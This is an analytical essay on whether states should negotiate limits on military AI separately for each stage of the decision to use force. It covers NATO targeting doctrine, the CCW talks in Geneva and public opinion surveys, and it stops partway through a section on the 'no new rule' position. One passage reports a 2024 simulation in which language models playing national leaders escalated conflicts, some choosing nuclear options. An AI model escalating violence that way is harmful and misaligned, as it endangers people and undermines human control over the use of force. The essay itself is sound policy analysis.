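# Negotiating limits on military AI separately for each stage of the decision to use force

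## The decision to use force and its stages

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for possible targets, to recommend which of them to strike and, in some weapons, to select and attack a target without a person approving that particular strike. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. Much of the discussion concerns the human-control norm, the broad principle that humans must keep control and judgment over the use of force, whatever the technology. The U.S. Department of Defense already has a version of this norm, which requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Such broad wording is easy to agree with but hard to apply, because it doesn't specify who must judge what, or when.

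States could instead break the principle of human control into separate promises about each stage of a decision to strike. These stages form the decision chain, which runs from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The promises could cover what sensors may flag, who checks a target, who approves the strike, and who can stop it. A promise that limits or requires something at only one stage is a stage-specific commitment. Roger Fisher, an American scholar of negotiation, called the general method fractionation, which means dividing a large dispute into smaller issues that the parties can settle separately. The question is whether it is better to seek one rule on human control or separate promises about separate stages.

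About 100 countries want legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended the talks by two years and left open whether any resulting rules would be binding.

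The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which is made up of state delegations, has drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

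International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to every strike made in one, whatever the delegations agree. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality). Attackers must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. These rules regulate how attackers choose and carry out strikes but, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses, they do not outlaw every attack that will harm civilians.

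### How a military decides to strike

NATO's 2021 doctrine on joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, lays out a cycle of six phases. Forces use the full cycle for targets that planners know about in advance. In the first phase, guidance, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approves the sets of targets that forces may consider, and the commander sets out what the operation should achieve. In the second phase, target development, analysts study the enemy as a system, identify which parts matter and build a file on each candidate. A validation board checks the candidates against the commander's aims and the law. Those that pass go on a joint target list or a restricted list. A separate no-strike list holds entities that law or policy protects, such as a working hospital.

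The third phase matches targets to weapons and estimates the harm each option would do to nearby people and property. In the fourth, the commander ranks the nominated targets and gives final approval. The fifth turns the approved list into orders for particular units, and the sixth measures what the strikes did and recommends whether to strike again. NATO also tells its staffs to keep formal records of their decisions and the advice they received, especially in the second phase, when a board accepts something as a valid target, and the fourth, when a commander approves attacking it.

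In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes the cycle as a series of filters. They include political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria, and each round shrinks the pool of candidates. The last filter, positive identification, comes after the commander's approval. Before firing, the crew must confirm by sight, electronic signals or other means that what is in front of them is the validated target.

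Many targets move or appear too late for this process, so militaries use a shorter sequence for them. It began with a prediction in October 1996 by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that it would soon be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. NATO adds another step, "exploit", before "assess".

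A sensor picks something up, and staff decide whether it deserves attention (find). Focused sensors identify the object and pin down its coordinates, while staff make a first estimate of the risk and of the time left to act (fix). Sensors then watch it continuously to keep the identification certain and to show how civilians nearby are moving (track). Staff check the limits on collateral damage and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, then choose a weapon and obtain final approval (target). The unit strikes and monitors the strike (engage), then looks for any opportunity it has created (exploit). Analysts work out whether the strike had the intended effect and whether to repeat it (assess).

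The criteria are the same as in the long cycle, but according to Sari, staff apply them less formally and in much less time, often to a target they know less about.

### Four stages

Both procedures fit, with some forcing, into four stages: sensing, targeting, authorization and execution.

| Stage | What happens | Planned targets | Fast targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting, locating and following things that may be targets | Intelligence collection, mostly feeding phase 2 | Find, fix, track |
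| Targeting | Working out what a thing is and whether it is a lawful and worthwhile target | Phases 1 to 3 | Identification during fix and track; legal and damage checks in "target" |
| Authorization | A person with the authority to do so approves the strike | Phase 4 | Final approval in "target" |
| Execution | Delivering the strike, monitoring it, stopping it if necessary and assessing the result | Phases 5 and 6 | Engage, exploit, assess |

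The vocabulary is a nuisance here, since the step that soldiers call "target" contains the approval and so falls partly under authorization.

The division into four stages is a simplification. In NATO doctrine, sensing continues after targeting begins, with tracking lasting until after the strike. The stages can also come in a different order. In one alternative procedure, "decide, detect, deliver, assess", staff first settle which types of target they want and what standard of identification a target must meet, and only then send sensors to look. Approval can also be given in parts. For time-sensitive targets, the joint commander issues a table in advance that states who may approve an engagement and how much collateral damage is acceptable, so part of the authorization for a strike may predate the sighting that led to it.

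Each stage involves a different act (noticing, judging, approving, striking), and states can make promises about an act even where its boundary is blurred. It is harder to say whether the boundaries are firm enough for legal obligations. Delegations in Geneva use different verbs, and have argued for two years over whether to write "identify, select and engage" or only some of those words.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

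Machines enter the decision chain in two forms. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends targeting decisions but does not itself apply force.

Autonomous weapons in this sense need not be new or especially sophisticated. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and Sari notes that it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that under the American definitions, whether a weapon is autonomous depends more on the operator's role than on the sophistication of the technology, and adds that there is no agreed international definition.

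Decision-support systems mostly help analysts handle more information than they could read themselves. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite imagery to detect, classify and track objects. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a particular address, and then suggests targets to analysts. Sari writes that at least one layer of human decision separates the output of such software from any physical force. In some cases the person deciding still has a real choice, but in others the software may reduce the decision to confirming what is on the screen.

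The distinction affects what any agreement would cover. The law that governs weapons applies to autonomous weapons, and the Group's drafts cover them. Decision-support software falls outside the Group's description of an autonomous weapon, even where the software has found the target, classified it and put it at the top of the list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", a common military name for the decision chain, as a weapon system in its own right, which would make some of this software part of a weapon system.

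A second set of terms describes the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of selecting a target and striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected; the Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The Pentagon classes a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous even if an operator can override it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

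The Pentagon directive that preceded the 2023 revision did not require a human in the loop, though people often assume that the United States does, and the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The phrase also describes only the last stage of the decision to use force, since an officer who approves every strike is in the loop even if software did everything before that.

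### A search for rocket launchers

Suppose an army is under fire from mobile rocket launchers, trucks that leave cover, fire a salvo and drive off within minutes. The army knows they operate in a district of farmland and small towns, but not where any one of them is at a given moment. Each stage of the response can involve people and machines in very different proportions.

At the sensing stage, analysts might watch drone video for a truck carrying launch tubes. More plausibly, software scans video from many drones at once and flags every vehicle of about the right shape, while radar traces rockets back to their launch point. Even in the most automated version, people have chosen which district to search, during which hours and for what kinds of object.

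At the targeting stage, a person or a system must establish that the flagged vehicle is a launcher. Software can compare it with a stored profile, produce a confidence score and check the location against other intelligence. An analyst can look at the same images and rule out a crane or a fire engine. The law requires this step. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) points out that a rocket launcher is by its nature a military objective, but that this does not establish whether the particular object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

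Authorization is the decision to strike this truck, now, with this weapon. A commander might see that the truck has parked beside an occupied farmhouse and choose a smaller warhead, or wait. Software can estimate the blast damage and recommend a weapon. If the army uses an autonomous weapon, an officer approves sending it into the district and the weapon finds its own target there, so no one separately decides whether to strike the truck.

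With some existing weapons, humans decide beforehand what kind of target the weapon may attack, and the weapon identifies the particular target. Israel's Harpy, a munition that can circle over an area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match. The Lieber Institute essay discusses it alongside the SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, which learns the characteristics of a type of target before a strike and compares them with what its optical seeker sees.

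During execution, the weapon guides itself or a person steers it. A supervisor with a live picture can call off the strike if a bus pulls up next to the target truck. Some weapons abort on their own under set conditions. Harpy, for example, breaks off if its target radar stops transmitting. Afterwards, software can compare images from before and after the strike, and a person or a program recommends whether to fire again.

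One sample commitment for each stage might then read:

- **Sensing:** automated sensors may nominate only vehicles, never people, and only inside an area and a period that a commander has fixed beforehand.
- **Targeting:** before a nominated vehicle becomes a target, a trained person examines the current evidence and confirms that this vehicle is a military objective.
- **Authorization:** a commander approves each strike individually.
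- **Execution:** for as long as the weapon can still turn away, a person can see the target area and has a working means of aborting the strike.

These commitments would restrict different armies in different ways. A supervised autonomous weapon could satisfy the sensing and execution commitments, since it could confine its search to the permitted area and obey an order to abort. It could not satisfy the other two, because it picks out a vehicle that no person has yet examined or approved for attack. A government that wants such weapons might therefore accept the first pair of commitments and refuse the second. An army that relies on decision-support software but already has officers approve each strike would give up very little by promising human approval.

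That last case also shows the main danger in promises about single stages, which is displacement. Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to a stage, weapon or method that the agreement does not cover. For example, the army hunting the launchers could accept only the authorization commitment. A commander would still approve every strike, but software could take over finding and classifying the trucks, sending forty of them an hour to the commander's screen, each with a recommended weapon. The army would be keeping its promise, but most of the judgment about what to attack would now take place at the targeting stage, which the promise does not cover.

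## The case for negotiating each stage separately

Negotiators who fractionate a dispute accept the risk of displacement in order to get at least some agreement. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who later co-wrote the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, set out the method in "Fractionating Conflict", a 1964 essay in the journal *Daedalus*. He started from the premise that governments partly choose the size of a dispute, because they decide how to describe what they disagree about. A government that wants a settlement can describe the dispute more narrowly.

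### How Fisher made disputes smaller

Fisher judged the size of a dispute by who the parties are, what physical thing they disagree about, what principle is at stake and what precedent a settlement would set. In October 1963, for example, Soviet guards held up American convoys on the road to West Berlin because the soldiers would not climb down from their trucks to be counted. This could be treated as a small dispute between a checkpoint officer and a convoy commander over one line of trucks and the proper way to count passengers, or as a large one between the Soviet Union and the United States over all military traffic to the city and the right of Western armies to be there.

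Fisher thought a settlement could set a precedent in two ways. It changes what people expect when the same question comes up again, so the headcount for one convoy might become the rule for every convoy. It also changes how they expect to settle other questions, for instance by talking or by sending tanks.

Negotiators can narrow a dispute over military AI in several ways. Two armies could negotiate instead of all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They could discuss one act, such as confirming that a truck is a rocket launcher, and leave aside whether a machine may ever decide to kill. They could also state in the agreement that it sets no precedent for other weapons, or let it expire after five years.

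Fisher conceded that keeping issues small has drawbacks. When governments negotiate two disputes together, each side can give way on the one it cares about less, which is called logrolling, and a government with a strong position in one dispute can use it as leverage in the other. Separating the disputes gives up both advantages. A patient opponent could also win a long series of disputes, each too small to be worth a fight.

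### The argument for military AI

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reached a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) by studying why some past attempts to ban or regulate weapons had worked. Success depended partly on whether states wanted the limit, given how horrible the weapon seemed compared with its military value. It also depended on feasibility, including how clear the limit was and whether states could tell if others were respecting it. They concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible, but that limits might be possible in specific cases.

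Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, favour arms control but suggest that it may be too early for it, because governments are still working out what they want from AI. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring anyone to give up a capability. For example, two armies might tell each other how they test targeting software.

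Neither work proposes four negotiations, one for each stage of the decision to use force. The argument for doing so has to be put together from Fisher's general theory and from what is known about military interests. It runs roughly as follows:

1. States object to limits at different stages, for different reasons. A navy that relies on automatic guns against incoming missiles has no time for a person to approve each shot, while an army that relies on software to find targets will care more about limits on the software.
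2. A broad rule on human control touches every stage, so it collects all of these objections.
3. A commitment about one stage meets only the objections to that stage, so it has a better chance of being accepted.
4. An early agreement gives the parties some trust in each other and a set of working definitions, which make the next agreement easier.

Step 1 is inferred from how armed forces fight, not from what delegations have said in Geneva. Steps 2 and 3 follow from it almost necessarily if states judge each commitment on its own merits. Step 4 is a prediction based on general theory.

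The arithmetic is less favourable, however, when every state has a veto. Three imaginary armies illustrate this for the four sample commitments on the rocket-launcher search. The first wants autonomous weapons that act faster than a person can approve. The second has officers approve every strike, but its software flags people as well as vehicles, and flags more of them than its analysts can check. The third expects the enemy to jam its radios, so it wants a person to choose and approve the target before launch and the weapon to finish the attack alone.

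| Commitment | Army with fast autonomous weapons | Army with targeting software | Army that expects jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: nominate only vehicles, within a fixed area and period | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Targeting: a person confirms each target | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Authorization: a commander approves each strike | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Execution: a person can watch and abort | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

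All three armies would refuse a single rule containing the four commitments. But if they must agree unanimously, they will not adopt any of the commitments separately either, since each has at least one opponent. Under consensus, splitting the rule helps only if at least one commitment has no opponents, which is less likely the more widely objections are spread. So if states object to different things, as the case against a broad rule assumes, narrow rules will also be hard to adopt.

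A supporter of fractionation can reply that the table shows where to divide the issues further. If the negotiators drop "only vehicles" from the sensing commitment and keep the fixed area and period, the army with targeting software may have no reason to refuse, and all three can sign. Alternatively, the two armies that accept the authorization commitment can adopt it between themselves, outside the CCW. But separate talks make it hard for the army that fears jamming to accept the abort requirement in return for something it wants more. Whether negotiators lose more by missing such trades than they gain from smaller issues is partly an empirical question, which experiments with bargaining agendas have addressed.

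Nuclear arms control offers some support for the prediction about trust and definitions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz recount that the two looked identical from the outside. Experts therefore built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads emitted. They knew what to measure because the treaty banned a specific missile, which would not have been true of a general promise of nuclear restraint. Fujimoto and Benz add that nobody yet has a comparable measurement for AI systems, so the example is stronger evidence for making specific promises than for expecting to be able to verify them.

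Step 4 is also in tension with Fisher's own advice. He wanted negotiators to limit the precedent a settlement would set, because parties give way more readily when the concession won't count against them later. But supporters of stage-by-stage talks hope the first agreement will set a precedent for the others. A government that opposes a general rule on human control may therefore refuse a harmless commitment on sensing because of what it expects to be asked for next.

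Negotiating each stage separately may also help agreements keep up with changes in AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating about it. A short agreement on one act could be finished sooner, and states could revise it without reopening everything else. Its wording matters at least as much as its length, because a rule that names a particular technique could be obsolete before it takes effect. A requirement that a commander approve each strike will mean the same thing whatever kind of model recommends the strike.

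### Public opinion in nine countries

Governments might accept a limit at one stage more readily if their citizens wanted it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people's views on military AI, with 1,000 respondents in each of the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026, using quotas to make each sample resemble the country's adult internet users. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

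Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The others were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The six uses were meant to vary in both lethality and amount of automation. Respondents were also asked how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

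The table gives the average answers for four of the uses and for the statement of principle, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Finds supply routes | Identifies air-strike targets | Suggests attacks | Destroys units without a human | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
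| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses above the lethal ones and the fully autonomous weapon lowest. Moving from software that suggests attacks to a system that carries them out alone lowered the average rating in every country, from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. The difference between identifying air-strike targets and suggesting attacks was usually much smaller, and it was close to zero in China and the United States. Only the British average for the autonomous weapon fell below 4, the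 middle of the scale, so most publics were uneasy about such weapons but did not reject them on balance.

This suggests that a commitment on human approval may well be the easiest to win support for and a limit on targeting software the hardest, but the survey doesn't isolate the stages. The autonomous weapon in the question finds, selects and attacks enemy units by itself, so it removes people from targeting, authorization and execution at once. A respondent who dislikes it might want a person to approve the strike, or might be satisfied if someone could stop it. To find out, a survey would have to describe the same weapon several times, changing the human's role at one stage only. Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether each use was appropriate, not whether the respondent's own country should promise to give it up.

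The question calls the autonomous weapon a defence system, which probably makes it look more acceptable than some other wordings would. The sample also leaves out the countries that matter most to a deal: Russia and Israel, which both oppose binding rules, and Ukraine, India, South Korea and Turkey. Many respondents had no view. In France, 28.5% chose "cannot assess" for the military questions, compared with 6.6% in China.

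Americans' strong agreement with the statement of principle is a problem for the case for negotiating each stage separately. They gave the statement an average of 6.05, but gave the weapon that seems to violate it 4.31. The comparison is rough, because the two questions use different scales and people tend to agree with statements that sound right. Still, the broad principle has at least as much public support as any narrow limit, which matters if governments respond to public opinion. The survey also supports the complaint that the principle is easier to endorse than to apply.

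Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected rival armies to have it. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support across the six uses taken together, but people rated the autonomous weapon about 0.17 points lower for each standard deviation of additional opposition.

Public unease therefore gives negotiators leverage at the point where a human drops out of the lethal decision, but little before that. Much of the investment in AI is going into the earlier stages. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces divides the work into "sense, make sense, and act", and Fujimoto and Benz treat AI as central to "make sense". A government could satisfy its voters with a promise about human approval of lethal force and automate every earlier stage with little resistance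 at home.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Negotiators can also divide limits by weapon, as they did in the CCW. This framework treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers, and a state can join by accepting as few as two of them. The approach suits physical weapons, which lawyers can define and inspectors can sometimes count. It works less well for AI, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and because targeting software isn't a weapon under the usual definitions.

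States could also divide the limits by type of target. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law, proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The public can understand this distinction, and investigators can sometimes check compliance from what was hit. But vehicles have people in them, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover a system that recommends people for a human officer to target.

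The Red Cross proposal also includes limits on place and duration, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from areas where civilians are present. The easiest cases are ships at sea and empty desert, where a mistake is less likely to kill bystanders. Geographic limits have the advantage that both sides can see them on a map. But armies fight over towns, so the rule would be hardest to keep in the places where civilians most need it.

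Negotiators could also divide limits by degree of autonomy. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, a 2024 paper by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans, an international consensus on levels of autonomy, and more openness about the weapons states have or plan. Agreed levels would help with any of these schemes, but giving a whole weapon a single level can hide differences between stages, such as when it searches by itself but fires only on command.

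Limits could also differ by the gravity of the decision. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 simulation in which five language models of the time played national leaders. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. That danger differs from software mistaking a fire engine for a rocket launcher, and a limit that addresses one may be useless against the other. The 2024 joint statement by the United States and China that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons covers one type of weapon at a single stage.

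Negotiating by stage adds coverage of software that never fires a weapon. A commitment that a trained person must examine the evidence applies whether the recommendation comes from a program in a headquarters or a chip in a missile. The drawback is that examining evidence leaves little physical trace, and the damage from a strike looks the same whether or not anyone did it. The best commitments may combine the methods, as the sensing commitment in the rocket-launcher example does by specifying a type of target, an area and a period in a rule about one stage.

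### Whether narrow agreements are trivial

Critics often object that states sign narrow agreements only when they already comply with them. For example, an army whose officers already approve every strike could promise human approval without changing its practice.

I think the best reply a supporter could give is that a promise may constrain an army seriously later even if it doesn't today. If an enemy begins to strike faster, or jams the links between operators and weapons, the army will be tempted to remove its officers from the decision sequence, and the promise will then be an obstacle. Scharre and Lamberth's history also supports seeking the promise early, since states are reluctant to give up weapons that have proved their military value. It should be easier to get the promise before states have bought the weapons and trained with them.

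This reply depends on the promise lasting once it begins to constrain states. If it lapses at that point, the charge is fair. States can withdraw from most arms treaties, and some treaties expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

Supporters can also argue that a narrow agreement can still be important. The Partial Test Ban of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests, but it stopped its members from testing in the atmosphere, where the fallout reached everyone. The Geneva talks have still produced no binding rule, so even a modest commitment would be a gain, unless it removed the pressure for a larger one.

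A commitment is trivial if no likely signatory would have to change a weapon, a procedure or a plan to meet it. A promise to use AI responsibly in targeting would require no such change. Limiting every automated search to a fixed area and period would affect weapons that can circle for hours looking for a target, and requiring a person to approve each strike would rule out sending an autonomous weapon into a district to choose its own targets.

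## The cases for one rule, one package or no new rule

Most participants in the Geneva talks prefer an alternative to separate promises about each stage. Humanitarian organisations and many governments want one binding rule that keeps people in control of the use of force as a whole. The Group of Governmental Experts drafted a single package in which no part would be agreed until every part was. The United States and Russia hold that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that states therefore need no new legal limits at any stage.

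### One rule for the whole use of force

Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons do to civilians, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The organisation belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch co-founded. Human Rights Watch (2025) told delegations that it and the coalition had consistently called for such control over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also called for it during the 2026 conference, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

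These organisations want to prevent attacks that nobody has really decided on, which can happen in several ways. In the search for rocket launchers, an officer might approve a strike on a truck without knowing why the software selected it, or a supervisor with an abort switch might have too poor a picture to tell the truck from a bus. A person is involved in both cases but does not understand enough to control the result. Stop Killer Robots argues that control requires an adequate understanding of what a weapon will do where it is used, which depends partly on how predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable the system is. Designers and testers largely settle those qualities before any launch, so a promise about a single stage could easily fail to cover them.

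Legal responsibility is another reason. One delegation at the Group's September 2026 session defended the words "human control", arguing that someone must be able to establish who is responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, according to a United Nations transcript. With four separate promises, the analyst, the commander and the operator might each keep theirs even though the strike as a whole broke the law.

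Supporters of one rule also fear that a partial rule would legitimize whatever it left out. Suppose states agreed only that a commander must approve each strike. A government that let software choose all the targets could then tell its own lawyers, its parliament and other states that the negotiators had discussed such software and decided not to restrict it. Ministers could also tell voters that they had dealt with killer robots, which would weaken the pressure for further limits.

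Requests from delegations and campaigners reflect some of this worry. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama insisted that nobody may interpret the Group's agreed text in a way that conflicts with existing legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "significant" removed from one paragraph because it invited permissive readings. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign warned that the talks had come to focus on compliance with existing law, and that the broader importance of human control "risks being downplayed".

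Drafters can address the legal half of this fear, but not the political half, with a clause stating that leaving an activity out of the agreement does not make it permitted. International humanitarian law would continue to apply to omitted activities with or without the clause.

### What the ICRC wants to add

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the Group's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but named two serious omissions. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

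The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Such a weapon would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, because the law protects them. Police forces might acquire the same weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons too.

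The limit to objects that are military by nature addresses the risk that a target's legal status will change over time. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus becomes a civilian object again once the troops get off and it returns to ordinary service. A weapon given the bus as a target in the morning could still strike it in the afternoon, after that change. The risk is much lower with a tank.

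### Schelling's argument for simple limits

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, gave a more general reason to distrust finely divided rules. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he considered why the main armies in Europe did not use their stocks of poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Many partial limits were conceivable, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and some might have suited both sides better than complete abstention. But complete abstention avoided the questions that a partial limit would have raised about how much gas could be used, where and against whom.

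Simplicity matters because enemies at war can seldom negotiate details. Each has to guess which limit the other will observe, and both are likely to guess the one that needs no explanation. Breaches of a simple rule are also easier to recognise. A single gas shell breaks a rule of "no gas". If the rule allows a little gas, each side will suspect the other of using slightly more than it should.

This is a good argument for some of what the humanitarian organisations want. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is absolute, like Schelling's "no gas". The broad principle of meaningful human control is closer to "some gas", because control comes in degrees. An officer may have two minutes to consider a strike or twenty seconds, and may understand the software well or hardly at all.

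Some narrow promises are simple. For example, "A commander approves each strike" covers only the authorization stage and has no obvious gradations, at least on paper. Schelling's argument therefore favours clear limits over graded ones, whether broad or narrow. It does count against four stage-specific commitments, each with its own exceptions, because enemies would have more provisions to misread. The argument also applies less well to software than to gas, because soldiers know when an enemy has gassed them but cannot see whether an enemy officer approved a strike.

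### Two tiers of weapons

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. The ICRC would ban those that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. States would require human supervision of all others and apply the limits on targets, area and duration that the ICRC proposed in 2021.

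Such a scheme divides the subject by system, because a ban must apply to something a government can choose not to build or buy. The features that put a weapon in the banned tier also belong to the weapon and its use as a whole. Harpy, a munition that hunts radars, would be in the restricted tier. If engineers gave it software for recognising people, it would move to the banned tier, even though it would still search, match, dive and explode in the same order.

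The restricted tier contains limits that resemble stage-specific commitments, such as a fixed search area or a means of aborting the attack. But these limits would apply together, so a state could not accept the search area and refuse the means of aborting. Both tiers cover only weapons, so neither would apply to decision-support software.

Spain told the September meeting that the two-tier structure had begun as a priority of many delegations and that all had eventually accepted it. France also saw the structure in the Group's final text, but Cuba listed it among the things missing from the text. Brazil complained that the clear language on prohibitions had been diluted. The Group evidently kept the structure while weakening the prohibitions in its first tier.

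### One package

Members of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a single document, the rolling text. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, first put it forward in 2024 and revised it as they argued. The *Rolling text* (2025) began with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This made it a package deal, an agreement that settles several issues together and binds nobody on one until all of them are settled.

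The package rule protects a delegation that makes a concession early. A government might accept a broad definition of autonomous weapons that covers its own missile-defence guns, because it expects the limits to make allowances for defence. If the definition became final at once, other delegations could insist on stricter limits, and the government would have nothing left to withhold. Under the package rule, it can withdraw its agreement to the definition. Delegations can therefore explore compromises without committing themselves, and can give way on one paragraph in return for another.

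The drawback is that any paragraph can still be removed until the end. When the Group met for its final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the rolling text had guided its work for about two and a half years. A government willing to accept no agreement was then in a strong position, because it could demand the removal of a paragraph and leave other governments to choose between a weaker text and none.

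Austria's account of that week fits this description. Its delegate told the September meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Brazil said the losses included references to reliability, predictability and traceability. The ICRC's August paper had asked delegations to preserve those requirements, as well as a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. According to Brazil, the final text also did not recognise that such a ban already follows from existing law. The limit to objects that are military by nature had been dropped earlier, between the December 2025 version and the draft that the ICRC examined.

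Not all of these losses can be blamed on the package, because each paragraph needed universal consent. A state that opposed the ban on unpredictable weapons could have blocked it just as easily in separate talks. The package might even have saved the ban if its supporters had refused to accept the rest of the text without it. They chose not to, and the Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

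This shows that a package protects only those who are prepared to walk away. All governments had the same formal right to withhold consent, but those that wanted new rules stood to lose a great deal if the talks collapsed, while those content with existing law stood to lose much less. The Group kept what everyone could accept and dropped the rest, which is roughly what separate negotiations under consensus would have produced.

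The package did bring agreement on some substantial points, including a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and a statement that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", and Germany's delegate said the process could have derailed in many ways.

The package never covered whether the result would be legally binding. The Group's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). Delegations therefore bargained over wording without knowing whether it would go into a treaty or a list of recommendations. That let opponents of a treaty take part, but it also gave them reason to resist any sentence that might later bind them.

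### No new rule

The American and Russian position is based on the fact that the law on armed conflict already applies to military AI. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* traces this view mainly to the idea that international law is "technologically neutral", meaning that it applies whatever tools an army uses. A commander who bombs a market has broken the law whether a person, a program or a map error put the market on the target list. Existing law also has a practical advantage, because a new treaty protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

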